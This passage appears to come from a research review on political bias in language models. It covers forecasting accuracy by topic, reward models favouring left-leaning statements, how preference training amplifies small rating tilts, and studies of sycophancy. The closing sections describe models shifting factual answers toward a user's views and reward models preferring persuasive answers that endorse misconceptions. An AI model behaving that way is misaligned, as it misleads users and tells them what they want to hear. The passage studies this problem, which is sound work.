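|---|---|---|
| Opinions and preferences | Santurkar and colleagues found a shift to the left, Haller and colleagues found mixed changes, Ceron and colleagues found the same direction at every stage, and Bladon and Bent found shifts towards the maker's side in six of seven models | Results after each stage for more than one model family, with a control for drift |
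| Tone | Tam found that balanced text replaced partisan text in one model | Other models and tuning methods, and a check on whether the balanced text is accurate |
| Accuracy | AlDahoul and Zaki found higher discernment in all six models, while Lee and colleagues found that two Qwen base models already had an accuracy gap in favour of pro-intervention findings | Errors at each stage, counted separately for claims that favour each side, and a matched test on subjects censored in China |
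| Calibration | None of these studies reports ECE or Brier scores on political claims before and after tuning | Confidence and accuracy at each stage, for each side's claims and for equally difficult nonpolitical ones |

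## Are forecasts worse on politically prominent questions?

Most tests of political accuracy depend on a disputable answer key, such as a set of published economic estimates. Forecasting avoids much of this problem. If a model estimates the chance that unemployment will exceed 5% in September, the official figure later settles the question. Nobody knew the answer when the developer trained the model, so the model can't have memorised it and raters can't have rewarded it for a particular answer. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that uses only questions about events that have not yet happened.

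Forecasts also come as probabilities, so researchers can measure calibration directly. However, forecasts don't test everything that people disagree about. A model could predict the unemployment rate accurately and still be wrong about how the minimum wage affected it.

### Why raw scores mislead

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. If 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. If half of them happen, saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

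In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate these influences. After sorting the forecasts into groups that share the same probability, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share for the whole set. Higher is better, because the model is separating likely events from unlikely ones.
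- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends only on the questions.

Suppose half of 100 political events happen. A model gives 50 of the 100 events a probability of 100%, and 40 of those happen. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0%, and 10 of those happen. In each group, the forecast differs by 0.2 from the share of events that happened, so reliability is 0.2², or 0.04. That share differs by 0.3 from the base rate of 0.5, so resolution is 0.3², or 0.09.

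Of 100 less prominent events, only 10 happen. The model gives 50 of the 100 events a probability of 20%, and all 10 that happen are in this group. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0%.

| Questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Less prominent | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 11% |

Skill is the percentage by which the model improves on always forecasting the base rate, or 1 − Brier score ÷ uncertainty. The political forecasts have a worse Brier score than the others, and they are overconfident while the others are perfectly calibrated. But the political forecasts have more skill, so whether the model is worse at politics depends on the measure used.

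### Results by topic

An early test by the blogger dynomight, *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), asked GPT-4 to forecast the answers to 5,000 questions from Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time. But it scored better on politics than on science, and the three-part split showed that most of this advantage came from better calibration rather than easier questions. The test was rough, since many questions concerned users' private lives and GPT-4 itself assigned the topics.

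Four later studies also report scores by topic:

- Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with news summaries. The questions dated from the second half of 2024.
- Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 25 questions in each of six topics, from the first seven months of 2025.
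- Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on future events.
- Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a similar exchange. About half were settled after June 2025, and the table uses only those.

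The table gives Brier scores, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Study and model | Politics | Geopolitics | Economics or finance | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, o3 | 0.120 (over 80) | – | 0.135 (over 80) | 0.165 (32) |
| Karkar and Chopra, GPT-5 without news | 0.21 (25) | 0.14 (25) | 0.26 (25) | 0.28 (25) |
| Nel, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.172 (24, elections only) | – | 0.326 (4) | 0.193 (83) |
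| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.179 (64) | 0.102 (34) | 0.101 (14) | 0.205 (243) |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.219 (64) | 0.229 (34) | 0.218 (14) | 0.208 (243) |

Models usually get some of their better raw scores on politics. Eleven of the 12 models Lu tested scored better on politics than on economics, and five of the six that Li and colleagues tested scored better on politics than on sport. But three of the four studies don't give the base rates by topic needed to calculate skill. The economics questions may also have been harder. Lu notes that they often split one figure into ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%.

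Nel does give base rates, and adjusting for them reverses the result. Only 20.8% of the election events happened, so always forecasting that rate would have scored 0.165. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.172, about 4% worse. In sport, where 34.9% of events happened, it scored about 15% better than always forecasting the base rate. But 24 election questions are too few to rely on. If Claude gave one event a 10% chance and it happened, that would add 0.033 to the election score, more than the gap between its election and sport scores.

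Nel's topic scores leave out 55 questions on other political matters and 30 on companies. Judging from the overall score, Claude averaged about 0.265 on these 85 questions, which is worse than the 0.246 it would have scored by forecasting each group's base rate. This suggests that Claude forecast poorly on the political questions, the company questions or both.

Calibration by topic is even less certain. In Karkar and Chopra's test, GPT-5's ECE was 0.09 for geopolitics, 0.17 for politics, 0.20 for finance and 0.26 for sport. Sorting 25 questions into bands leaves only a few in each. If a band holds five events that each have an even chance of happening, the share that happens will differ from 50% by an average of 19 percentage points by chance.

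Some of the models may also have reported a different kind of confidence from the one requested. Nel asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once, so it was probably reporting its confidence in its own answer. Its reported ECE of 0.395 is therefore weak evidence about its calibration. Karkar and Chopra report that GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions with a Brier score of 0.40. That score is too high for probabilities that agreed with its answers, which would have given at most 0.34 (up to 1 for each wrong answer and 0.25 for each right one).

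Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. With search access, GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.173, a skill of 27%, and an ECE of 0.058. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate, but its ECE was 0.110. Average scores across eight models were worst for culture and weather and best for health, with politics in between. Base rates again differed by topic: the event happened in 73% of the 33 political questions and 49% of the 65 economic ones. Always forecasting those rates would give Brier scores of 0.20 on politics and 0.25 on economics.

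The best-known rankings provide less evidence about politics. In Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042 on 1,367 Kalshi events, compared with 0.069 for market prices. However, 76% of those events were in sport and 7% in politics. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) on that benchmark by July 2026. The institute reports separate results for questions from markets and from data series, but not for political questions. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

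### How prominence affects a forecast

Political questions tend to attract more attention than other questions, which can make them easier or harder to answer for reasons unrelated to political bias. Li and colleagues measured prominence by trading volume. On events settled after June 2025, all four Claude models scored worse on the most heavily traded third of questions than on the least traded third, by 0.005 to 0.019. On events settled before 2025, which the models could have read about in training, they scored better on the most traded third. Li and colleagues infer that prominent events are easy to remember but hard to predict. This is plausible, but with roughly 500 questions in each group, chance could produce gaps of this size. The models also made similar errors on the same questions, so agreement among the four adds little evidence.

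News coverage can help or mislead a forecaster. *Future-as-Label* (2026) suggests coverage as one reason models did better on Metaculus questions than on computer-generated ones. Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, it correctly answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines about a likely increase, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence. Across all 25 political questions, news improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18 but worsened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.22 to 0.26.

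Wang and colleagues found that searching improved forecasts less in politics than in finance. They used the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better. Searching raised the average index by 4.3 points in finance and 2.1 in politics, and lowered it by 0.7 in geopolitics. They attribute this to differences in news coverage, because financial news often contains decisive facts, while reports on open geopolitical questions consist largely of commentary and competing predictions.

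Searches can also reveal the outcome. A web page with an old date may contain newer text, and major political events produce many later articles. Wang and colleagues used a second model to screen pages for information from after the forecast date, and it withheld 16% of them. When a reader suggested that GPT-4's training data might have included some political outcomes, dynomight could not rule it out, but replied that a leak should have improved resolution more than calibration, and the opposite had happened.

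Prominent questions often have an active betting market, and a model given the price can copy it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models forecast best when given both market prices and news. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published analysis of ForecastBench, concludes that models contribute almost nothing beyond the price. If so, a model's good score on political questions may mostly reflect traders' judgement.

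Using the market as a baseline for difficulty, as Yang and colleagues recommend, has a related problem. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades and found that political prices stay too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political price of 70 cents a week before the result, nominally a 70% chance, corresponds to a chance of about 83%. A forecaster could therefore beat the market on politics by taking its prices and shifting each one away from 50%, without knowing anything about the events. The same adjustment would fail on short-term weather questions, where prices are already too extreme.

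Models also refuse some political questions. In two of Wang and colleagues' four test conditions, GPT-6 Astra left 22 of the 287 questions unanswered, most of them political. In Lu's test, two DeepSeek models gave no answer to nine questions about China and Taiwan, which Lu attributes to censorship. Skipping the hardest or easiest questions can make a model's average score look better or worse than it should.

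### Errors that favour one party

A direct test of partisan error would average a model's probabilities of a Democratic win across races between a Democrat and a Republican, then subtract the share of those races that Democrats won. Suppose the model gives Democrats an average of 55% in evenly matched races, an error of 5 percentage points. The share of n independent races that Democrats win has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so it would take 400 races for the error to be twice the standard deviation.

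The results of races held on the same day are strongly correlated, so one election can make a partisan forecaster look excellent. Donald Trump won all seven battleground states in 2024, and a forecaster who was certain that he would win them all would have had a Brier score of zero, the best possible. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports daily Brier scores for those states in the final month, which average 0.18 for Kalshi, 0.21 for *The Economist*'s polling model and 0.23 for FiveThirtyEight's. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.8, the seven contain about as much information as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent races.

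*LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) found that models generally favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones, except for 2016, probably because the training data included Trump's victory. This is evidence of directional error, but preference training need not have caused it. According to *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025), polls underestimated Republicans in nearly every state in both 2016 and 2020. A model that relied on those polls would have erred in the Democrats' favour without being biased towards them.

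Studies of public opinion have found errors in a similar direction, though they test predictions of survey answers rather than events. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), many models predicted that 60–80% or more of people would view Kamala Harris favourably in 2024, while polls were close to evenly split. One possible explanation given in the study is that the models had less information about Harris. Errors about Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that three recent models predicted Republicans' answers less accurately than Democrats'. For a question on vaccine safety, the expected error rose with each step towards the Republican end of a seven-point scale. Lower accuracy about a party's voters could distort an election forecast in either direction.

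A Korean experiment shows that an error can look partisan when its main cause is something else, in this case models making regions too similar. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) used four models to simulate voters in the 2020 and 2024 general elections, and the simulations predicted the wrong winner both times. They underestimated each party in its own strongholds, the Democrats by about 30 points in South Jeolla and the conservatives by 25 to 28 points in Daegu. The national error looked like a conservative bias only because the conservative region has more voters.

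### Forecasts before and after tuning

No published study seems to compare a base model's forecasts with those of its tuned version, on politics or any other topic. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports that further training on forecasting lowered the Brier score of a "base" Phi-4 model from 0.221 to 0.200, but that model had already been tuned. The result shows that training aimed at accurate forecasts can improve them, but not how ordinary preference training affects them.

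One reader of dynomight's post expected base models to be better calibrated forecasters, because tuning had worsened GPT-4's calibration on exam questions. Another, Sune, pointed out that this doesn't follow. A base model may assign accurate probabilities to the next word, but when it writes "70%" it is predicting what number a person would write, and people are often poorly calibrated. Sune described a fairer method: give the model an account of the situation, have it continue the story many times, and count how often the event happens.

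The same method would need to work for tuned models, and it may not. Lu tried a related approach, asking models to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome after the event. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and GPT-4.1's from 0.154 to 0.184. Those changes are larger than most of the differences between topics, so a researcher who used stories for the base model and direct questions for the tuned one could mistake the effect of the format for the effect of tuning.

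## Do reward models and raters favour one side's claims?

The usual explanation of how preference training could favour one political side has several steps. Suppose most raters believe that a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment. When they compare two answers about it, they tend to choose the one they agree with. The reward model learns from these choices to score such answers higher, and reinforcement learning then makes the tuned model more likely to write them. Any step could fail. For example, raters might put their beliefs aside, or the reward model might learn something other than their preferences. Researchers have studied each step, but nobody seems to have traced a contested empirical claim through all of them.

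### Who the raters are and what they check

Developers have published little about their raters' politics. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey answered by 19 of the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. The survey didn't cover political views. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21 raters from an earlier OpenAI project, who were more likely to be White and American.

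Anthropic used American raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data at one stage. With so few raters, one person's opinions can affect the results. If each of the 20 supplied 4% of the comparisons on a political question, and one always chose the left's answer while everyone else split evenly, the left's answer would be chosen 52% of the time instead of 50%.

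Raters could still reward accuracy if they checked facts, but they seem to have done little checking. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled the training data, and reversed the order for the final evaluation. The evaluation guide included the example of a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail, where the answer should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear. A rater can judge that answer from memory, but judging an estimate of job losses could take hours of reading.

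Even when raters notice a factual error, it may have little effect on their choice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examined how ten types of error affected the overall scores people gave answers. Refusing to answer mattered most, and factual errors mattered much less. The study also suggests that raters form a quick impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge its individual faults. If so, a rater who dislikes an answer's conclusion might also think its facts are weaker, without meaning to favour a side.

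Some labels may not reflect any settled belief. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no real opinion. In two preference datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, whereas purely random answers would mostly weaken a political signal. They studied judgements of harm, so the size of this effect on factual claims is unknown.

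A broader group of raters might not reward left-leaning answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. When researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less of a lean and were more satisfied. Training on these people's ratings would probably have pushed the models towards neutral answers. The models' lean may therefore come from raters with different tastes, or from something other than raters' political preferences. People can see a slant in an accurate answer, so these results don't measure factual error.

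### Scores for left and right statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, raised the question of whether reward models have a political lean. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning view is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning view is that employers should decide.

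Three public reward models trained on standard preference datasets all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models favoured those statements more strongly, but the three also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Preference datasets combine several goals, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. To see what truthfulness would do alone, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements, with no human preference data. They used four sources:

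- science questions
- claims about people and things, based on Wikipedia
- TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions
- simple facts and falsehoods written by language models

In one science pair, the true statement is that the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation, and the false one is that it protects the earth from pollution. Very little of the material was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each source, which gave 12 combinations, and repeated each one five times with different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, the trained models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

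This result is surprising because nobody had expressed a political preference in the training data, but it isn't evidence of directional error. Many of the statements, such as those on whether the law should require paid leave, are value judgements that are neither true nor false. Others mix values with facts. For example, the claim that investing in clean energy will create jobs is paired with the claim that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A test for directional error would need pairs of contested empirical claims that researchers already know to be true or false.

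The two sets of statements may also differ in quality. A small language model gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have written less typical statements for the right, or the classifier may be worse at identifying conservative statements. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that text written by a language model can carry that model's biases.

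### Differences between topics

The lean varied greatly by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated it with a regression that predicts a statement's score from its topic, its political side and the reward model that scored it. The main effect for political side is the right's average score minus the left's on a baseline topic. Each listed topic also has an interaction term, which is how much its gap differs from the baseline gap. A topic's full gap is the sum of the two. In the ordinary reward models, the main effect was −0.516 and the interaction term for climate change was −0.855, so the full gap for climate change was −1.37.

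In the table, a negative gap favours the left. The truth-trained models had a main effect of −0.050.

| Topic | Interaction, ordinary models | Full gap, ordinary models | Full gap, truth-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.855 | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.344 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.153 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.083 | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | +0.033 | −0.48 | +0.15 |
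| Immigration | +0.167 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The ordinary models favoured the left by 0.35 on immigration, although a reader who looked only at the interaction terms would conclude that they favoured the right. The models favoured the right on only one of the 15 listed topics, taxation, and that gap is about one standard error from zero, so it could be due to chance.

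The ordinary and truth-trained models may use different scales, so the direction of their lean is easier to compare than its size. If reward scores predict raters' choices in the standard way, the ordinary models' score gaps imply that raters would choose the left-leaning statement about 80% of the time on climate change and 65% of the time on the minimum wage. The truth-trained models had almost no lean on the minimum wage.

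### Whose opinions score highest?

A different test gives a less simple picture. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion polls. Elle converted each question's scores into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people in 60 social groups who had chosen each answer. The reward models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme political views less well. One of the seven models, UltraRM, was also among the three that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left.

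The results also differ from those of Santurkar and colleagues, who found that tuned models answered more like liberal and well-educated Americans. One possible reason is that Elle's method compares the whole spread of answers. A reward model that gave four options nearly equal scores would put about 25% on each and best match the most evenly divided group, even if it favoured none of that group's typical answers. People with strong political views tend to agree with one another, which would also explain why the reward models matched them less well.

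The ranking of groups by how closely they matched a reward model was fairly similar across the models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Elle also told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, but this had little effect. A developer therefore probably can't correct a reward model's opinions just by adding an instruction.

### What could explain the lean?

Biased raters are one possible cause of the ordinary reward models' lean, and the instructions that raters follow are another. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the goals of making a model helpful, honest and harmless already contain assumptions that are more common on the left. For example, one of the right-leaning statements says that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. Even a conservative rater might reject it if asked to choose the less harmful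 answer. The instructions could therefore account for part of the ordinary models' lean, but neither they nor biased raters can explain why models trained only on true and false statements also leaned left.

Writing style could make a reward model appear to have a political view. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negative words, for example, the model could learn to mark down those words. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that used only single words and two- or three-word phrases. It showed a similar lean to the reward models when they trained it on facts written by language models, but not when they used the other three sources. Style may therefore explain the result for that one source. The classifier could not detect tone or sentence structure, so the test doesn't rule out subtler differences in style.

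Style can also influence reward models more than it influences raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers in several ways, such as by adding length, vagueness or jargon, and compared reward models' choices with people's. When the change was added vagueness or jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. In a sample of the data used to train them, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. A slight imbalance in the labels may have become a strong bias in the reward model. The same could happen with a political imbalance, although Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test for it. A reward for vagueness could also encourage false balance, because a vague answer commits to less.

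A reward model's bias may also come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships.

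Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early in training but then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others. The starting models had already been tuned, but their base versions showed the same difference, which suggests that it began in pretraining.

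These experiments show that a reward model can reflect values its raters never expressed, though they did not measure left-right lean. A political lean from pretraining could therefore affect a tuned model in two ways. The penalty for diverging from the starting model helps to preserve the lean, and a reward model built on a similar base may also score answers with that lean more highly.

It is less clear whether pretraining explains the truth-trained models' lean. They all started from Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's training text. But when they tested a larger Pythia model on eight policy areas, it had no statistically significant position in four and slightly favoured stricter migration policy, whereas the truth-trained models leaned left on immigration. This is only weak evidence against the pretraining explanation,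 because small base models often give unusable answers to opinion questions. A better test would be to train reward models from several base models on the same true and false statements and compare their leans.

The remaining possibility is that left-leaning statements are more often true, at least on some topics, such as climate change, where many people on the right reject well-supported findings. But the truth-trained models leaned further left on labour unions than on climate change, and they leaned right on the death penalty. Much of the disagreement about unions and the death penalty is about values, which suggests that the models learned something other than which political statements are true.

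The lean was also strongest on different topics in the two groups of reward models. Across all 15 topics, the two groups' interaction terms correlate at only about 0.16. If truth were the main cause of both leans, the same topics should stand out in each group. The ordinary models' lean therefore probably has other sources, which could include raters, their instructions and different base models.

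### From a small tilt to a confident answer

A small tilt in the reward could have a large effect on a tuned model if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. Suppose a model gives the left's answer to a contested question a probability of 0.50, and the reward for this answer is 0.1 higher than for the right's. Preference training adds the reward difference, divided by the penalty's strength β, to the log-odds of the left's answer. If β is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 1 and the probability becomes 0.73, but if β is 0.5, they rise by 0.2 and the probability becomes only 0.55.

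A small imbalance in raters' choices is enough to produce a reward difference of 0.1. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will learn this difference if they choose the left's answer 52.5% of the time, which would happen if one rater in 20 always chose it and the other 19 split evenly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for answers that agree with the user. If the reward model can represent raters' preferences accurately, a systematic bias in their choices determines which kind of answer gets the higher reward, and training can then amplify that bias. The same argument applies to a bias towards one side's claims.

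Real training may use a much weaker penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, and at that value a reward difference of 0.1 would move the probability from 0.50 to 0.993. But the formula describes the end point of training, and developers may stop well before a model reaches it. Leng and colleagues found that reward models strongly favoured confident wording, yet training on such rewards had only small and inconsistent effects on calibration. A political tilt in the rewards could also have a smaller effect than the formula predicts.

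The evidence from political training data is not specific to preference training either. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions in OLMo 3's tuning data with those in four pretraining datasets. The documents used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took significantly stronger positions in five of eight policy areas, while those used for preference training (DPO) did so in three.

If preference training favours one side's answers, the effect should be greatest on claims the model was already uncertain about. The table shows the effect of a reward difference of 0.1 at different starting probabilities.

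| Starting probability of the favoured answer | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 0.232 | 0.120 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.917 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

A small shift in the log-odds changes a probability p by approximately p(1 − p) times the shift. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.50, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A model that is nearly certain that human activity warms the climate would therefore barely change its answer, while one that is unsure about the minimum wage could change its answer a lot. A large enough shift would change even a nearly certain answer. At β = 0.02, a starting probability of 0.01 would rise to 0.60.

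The change on uncertain claims could badly damage calibration. Suppose the starting model gives every claim in a set a probability of 0.50, and half of each side's claims are true. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give the left's claims 0.73 and the right's 0.27. It would be overconfident in the left's claims by 0.23 and underconfident in the right's by the same amount, and its Brier score would worsen from 0.25 to about 0.30.

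Raters' knowledge also protects settled claims more than uncertain ones. If most raters recognise a false answer, they will mark it down whichever side it favours. Suppose this gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.5. A political bonus of 0.1 for the false answer would reduce the advantage to 0.4, and training would still favour the truth. When raters can't tell which answer is correct, the political bonus determines which answer training favours. Evaluators who test only claims with clear answers could therefore miss most of the effect.

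## Does the model change its facts to suit the person asking?

Raters who prefer answers they agree with can teach a model a fixed political lean, but they can also teach it to agree with whoever is asking. If progressive and conservative raters each judge answers to their own questions, the reward model may learn to score answers higher when they fit the user's views. Training on that reward would encourage sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want.

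A sycophantic model's error changes with the user, while a model with a fixed lean gives everyone the same error. The table shows the confidence that four imaginary models express in a set of claims that please the right, such as that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Of these claims, 60% are true.

| Model | Confidence, conservative user | Confidence, progressive user | Average error |
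|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fixed left lean | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Sycophantic | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left lean and sycophantic | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The sycophantic model's errors average to zero, but it pushes each user further towards their own side's view. The last model would appear perfectly calibrated if a conservative tested it, but would show an error of −0.20 if a progressive did.

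A model is sometimes right to change its answer in response to a user. If someone who runs a restaurant reports cutting staff after a wage rise, that is a little evidence about the effect of wage rises. The user's political party is almost no evidence about that effect.

### Agreement before and after preference training

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models short biographies of invented users, followed by questions on politics, philosophy or language research. They counted how often a model chose the answer that matched the user's views. Larger models did so more often, but the amount of RLHF made little difference, and base models were about as sycophantic as the rest. They suggested that base models learn this from internet text, which contains many conversations between like-minded people.

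That result may not hold for base models in general. When other researchers ran the language research questions on OpenAI's base models, the models chose the matching answer only 53–57% of the time, where chance is 50%, and larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two of OpenAI's tuned models were clearly sycophantic. A base model predicts how a text will continue, so how often it agrees probably depends on the kind of conversation the prompt resembles. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may also contribute. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Wei and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made them more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political ones.

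Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the data used for preference training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

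However, users are often correct, so agreeing with them is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

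| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers | +8.6 | +14.2 | +7.8 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | +1.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But in two of the three datasets, the preference was more than half as strong on contested factual claims as on valid ones. Contested claims here have substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides, so rewarding a model for endorsing them could teach it to express too much confidence.

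Raters may also fail to recognise that an agreeable answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Claude 2 (an Anthropic model) on 266 common misconceptions, pairing a persuasive answer that endorsed each one with a correct answer. The persuasive answer scored higher 95% of the time when the correct answer was a bare correction. When the correct answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers were also less reliable on harder misconceptions.

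Training on such rewards has mixed effects. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses agreed with users' wrong answers less often.

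Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, using reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Llama model with another language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, the judge rewarded one copy for expressing the value and another for expressing its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown during training. This shows that a reward can increase sycophancy, but the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

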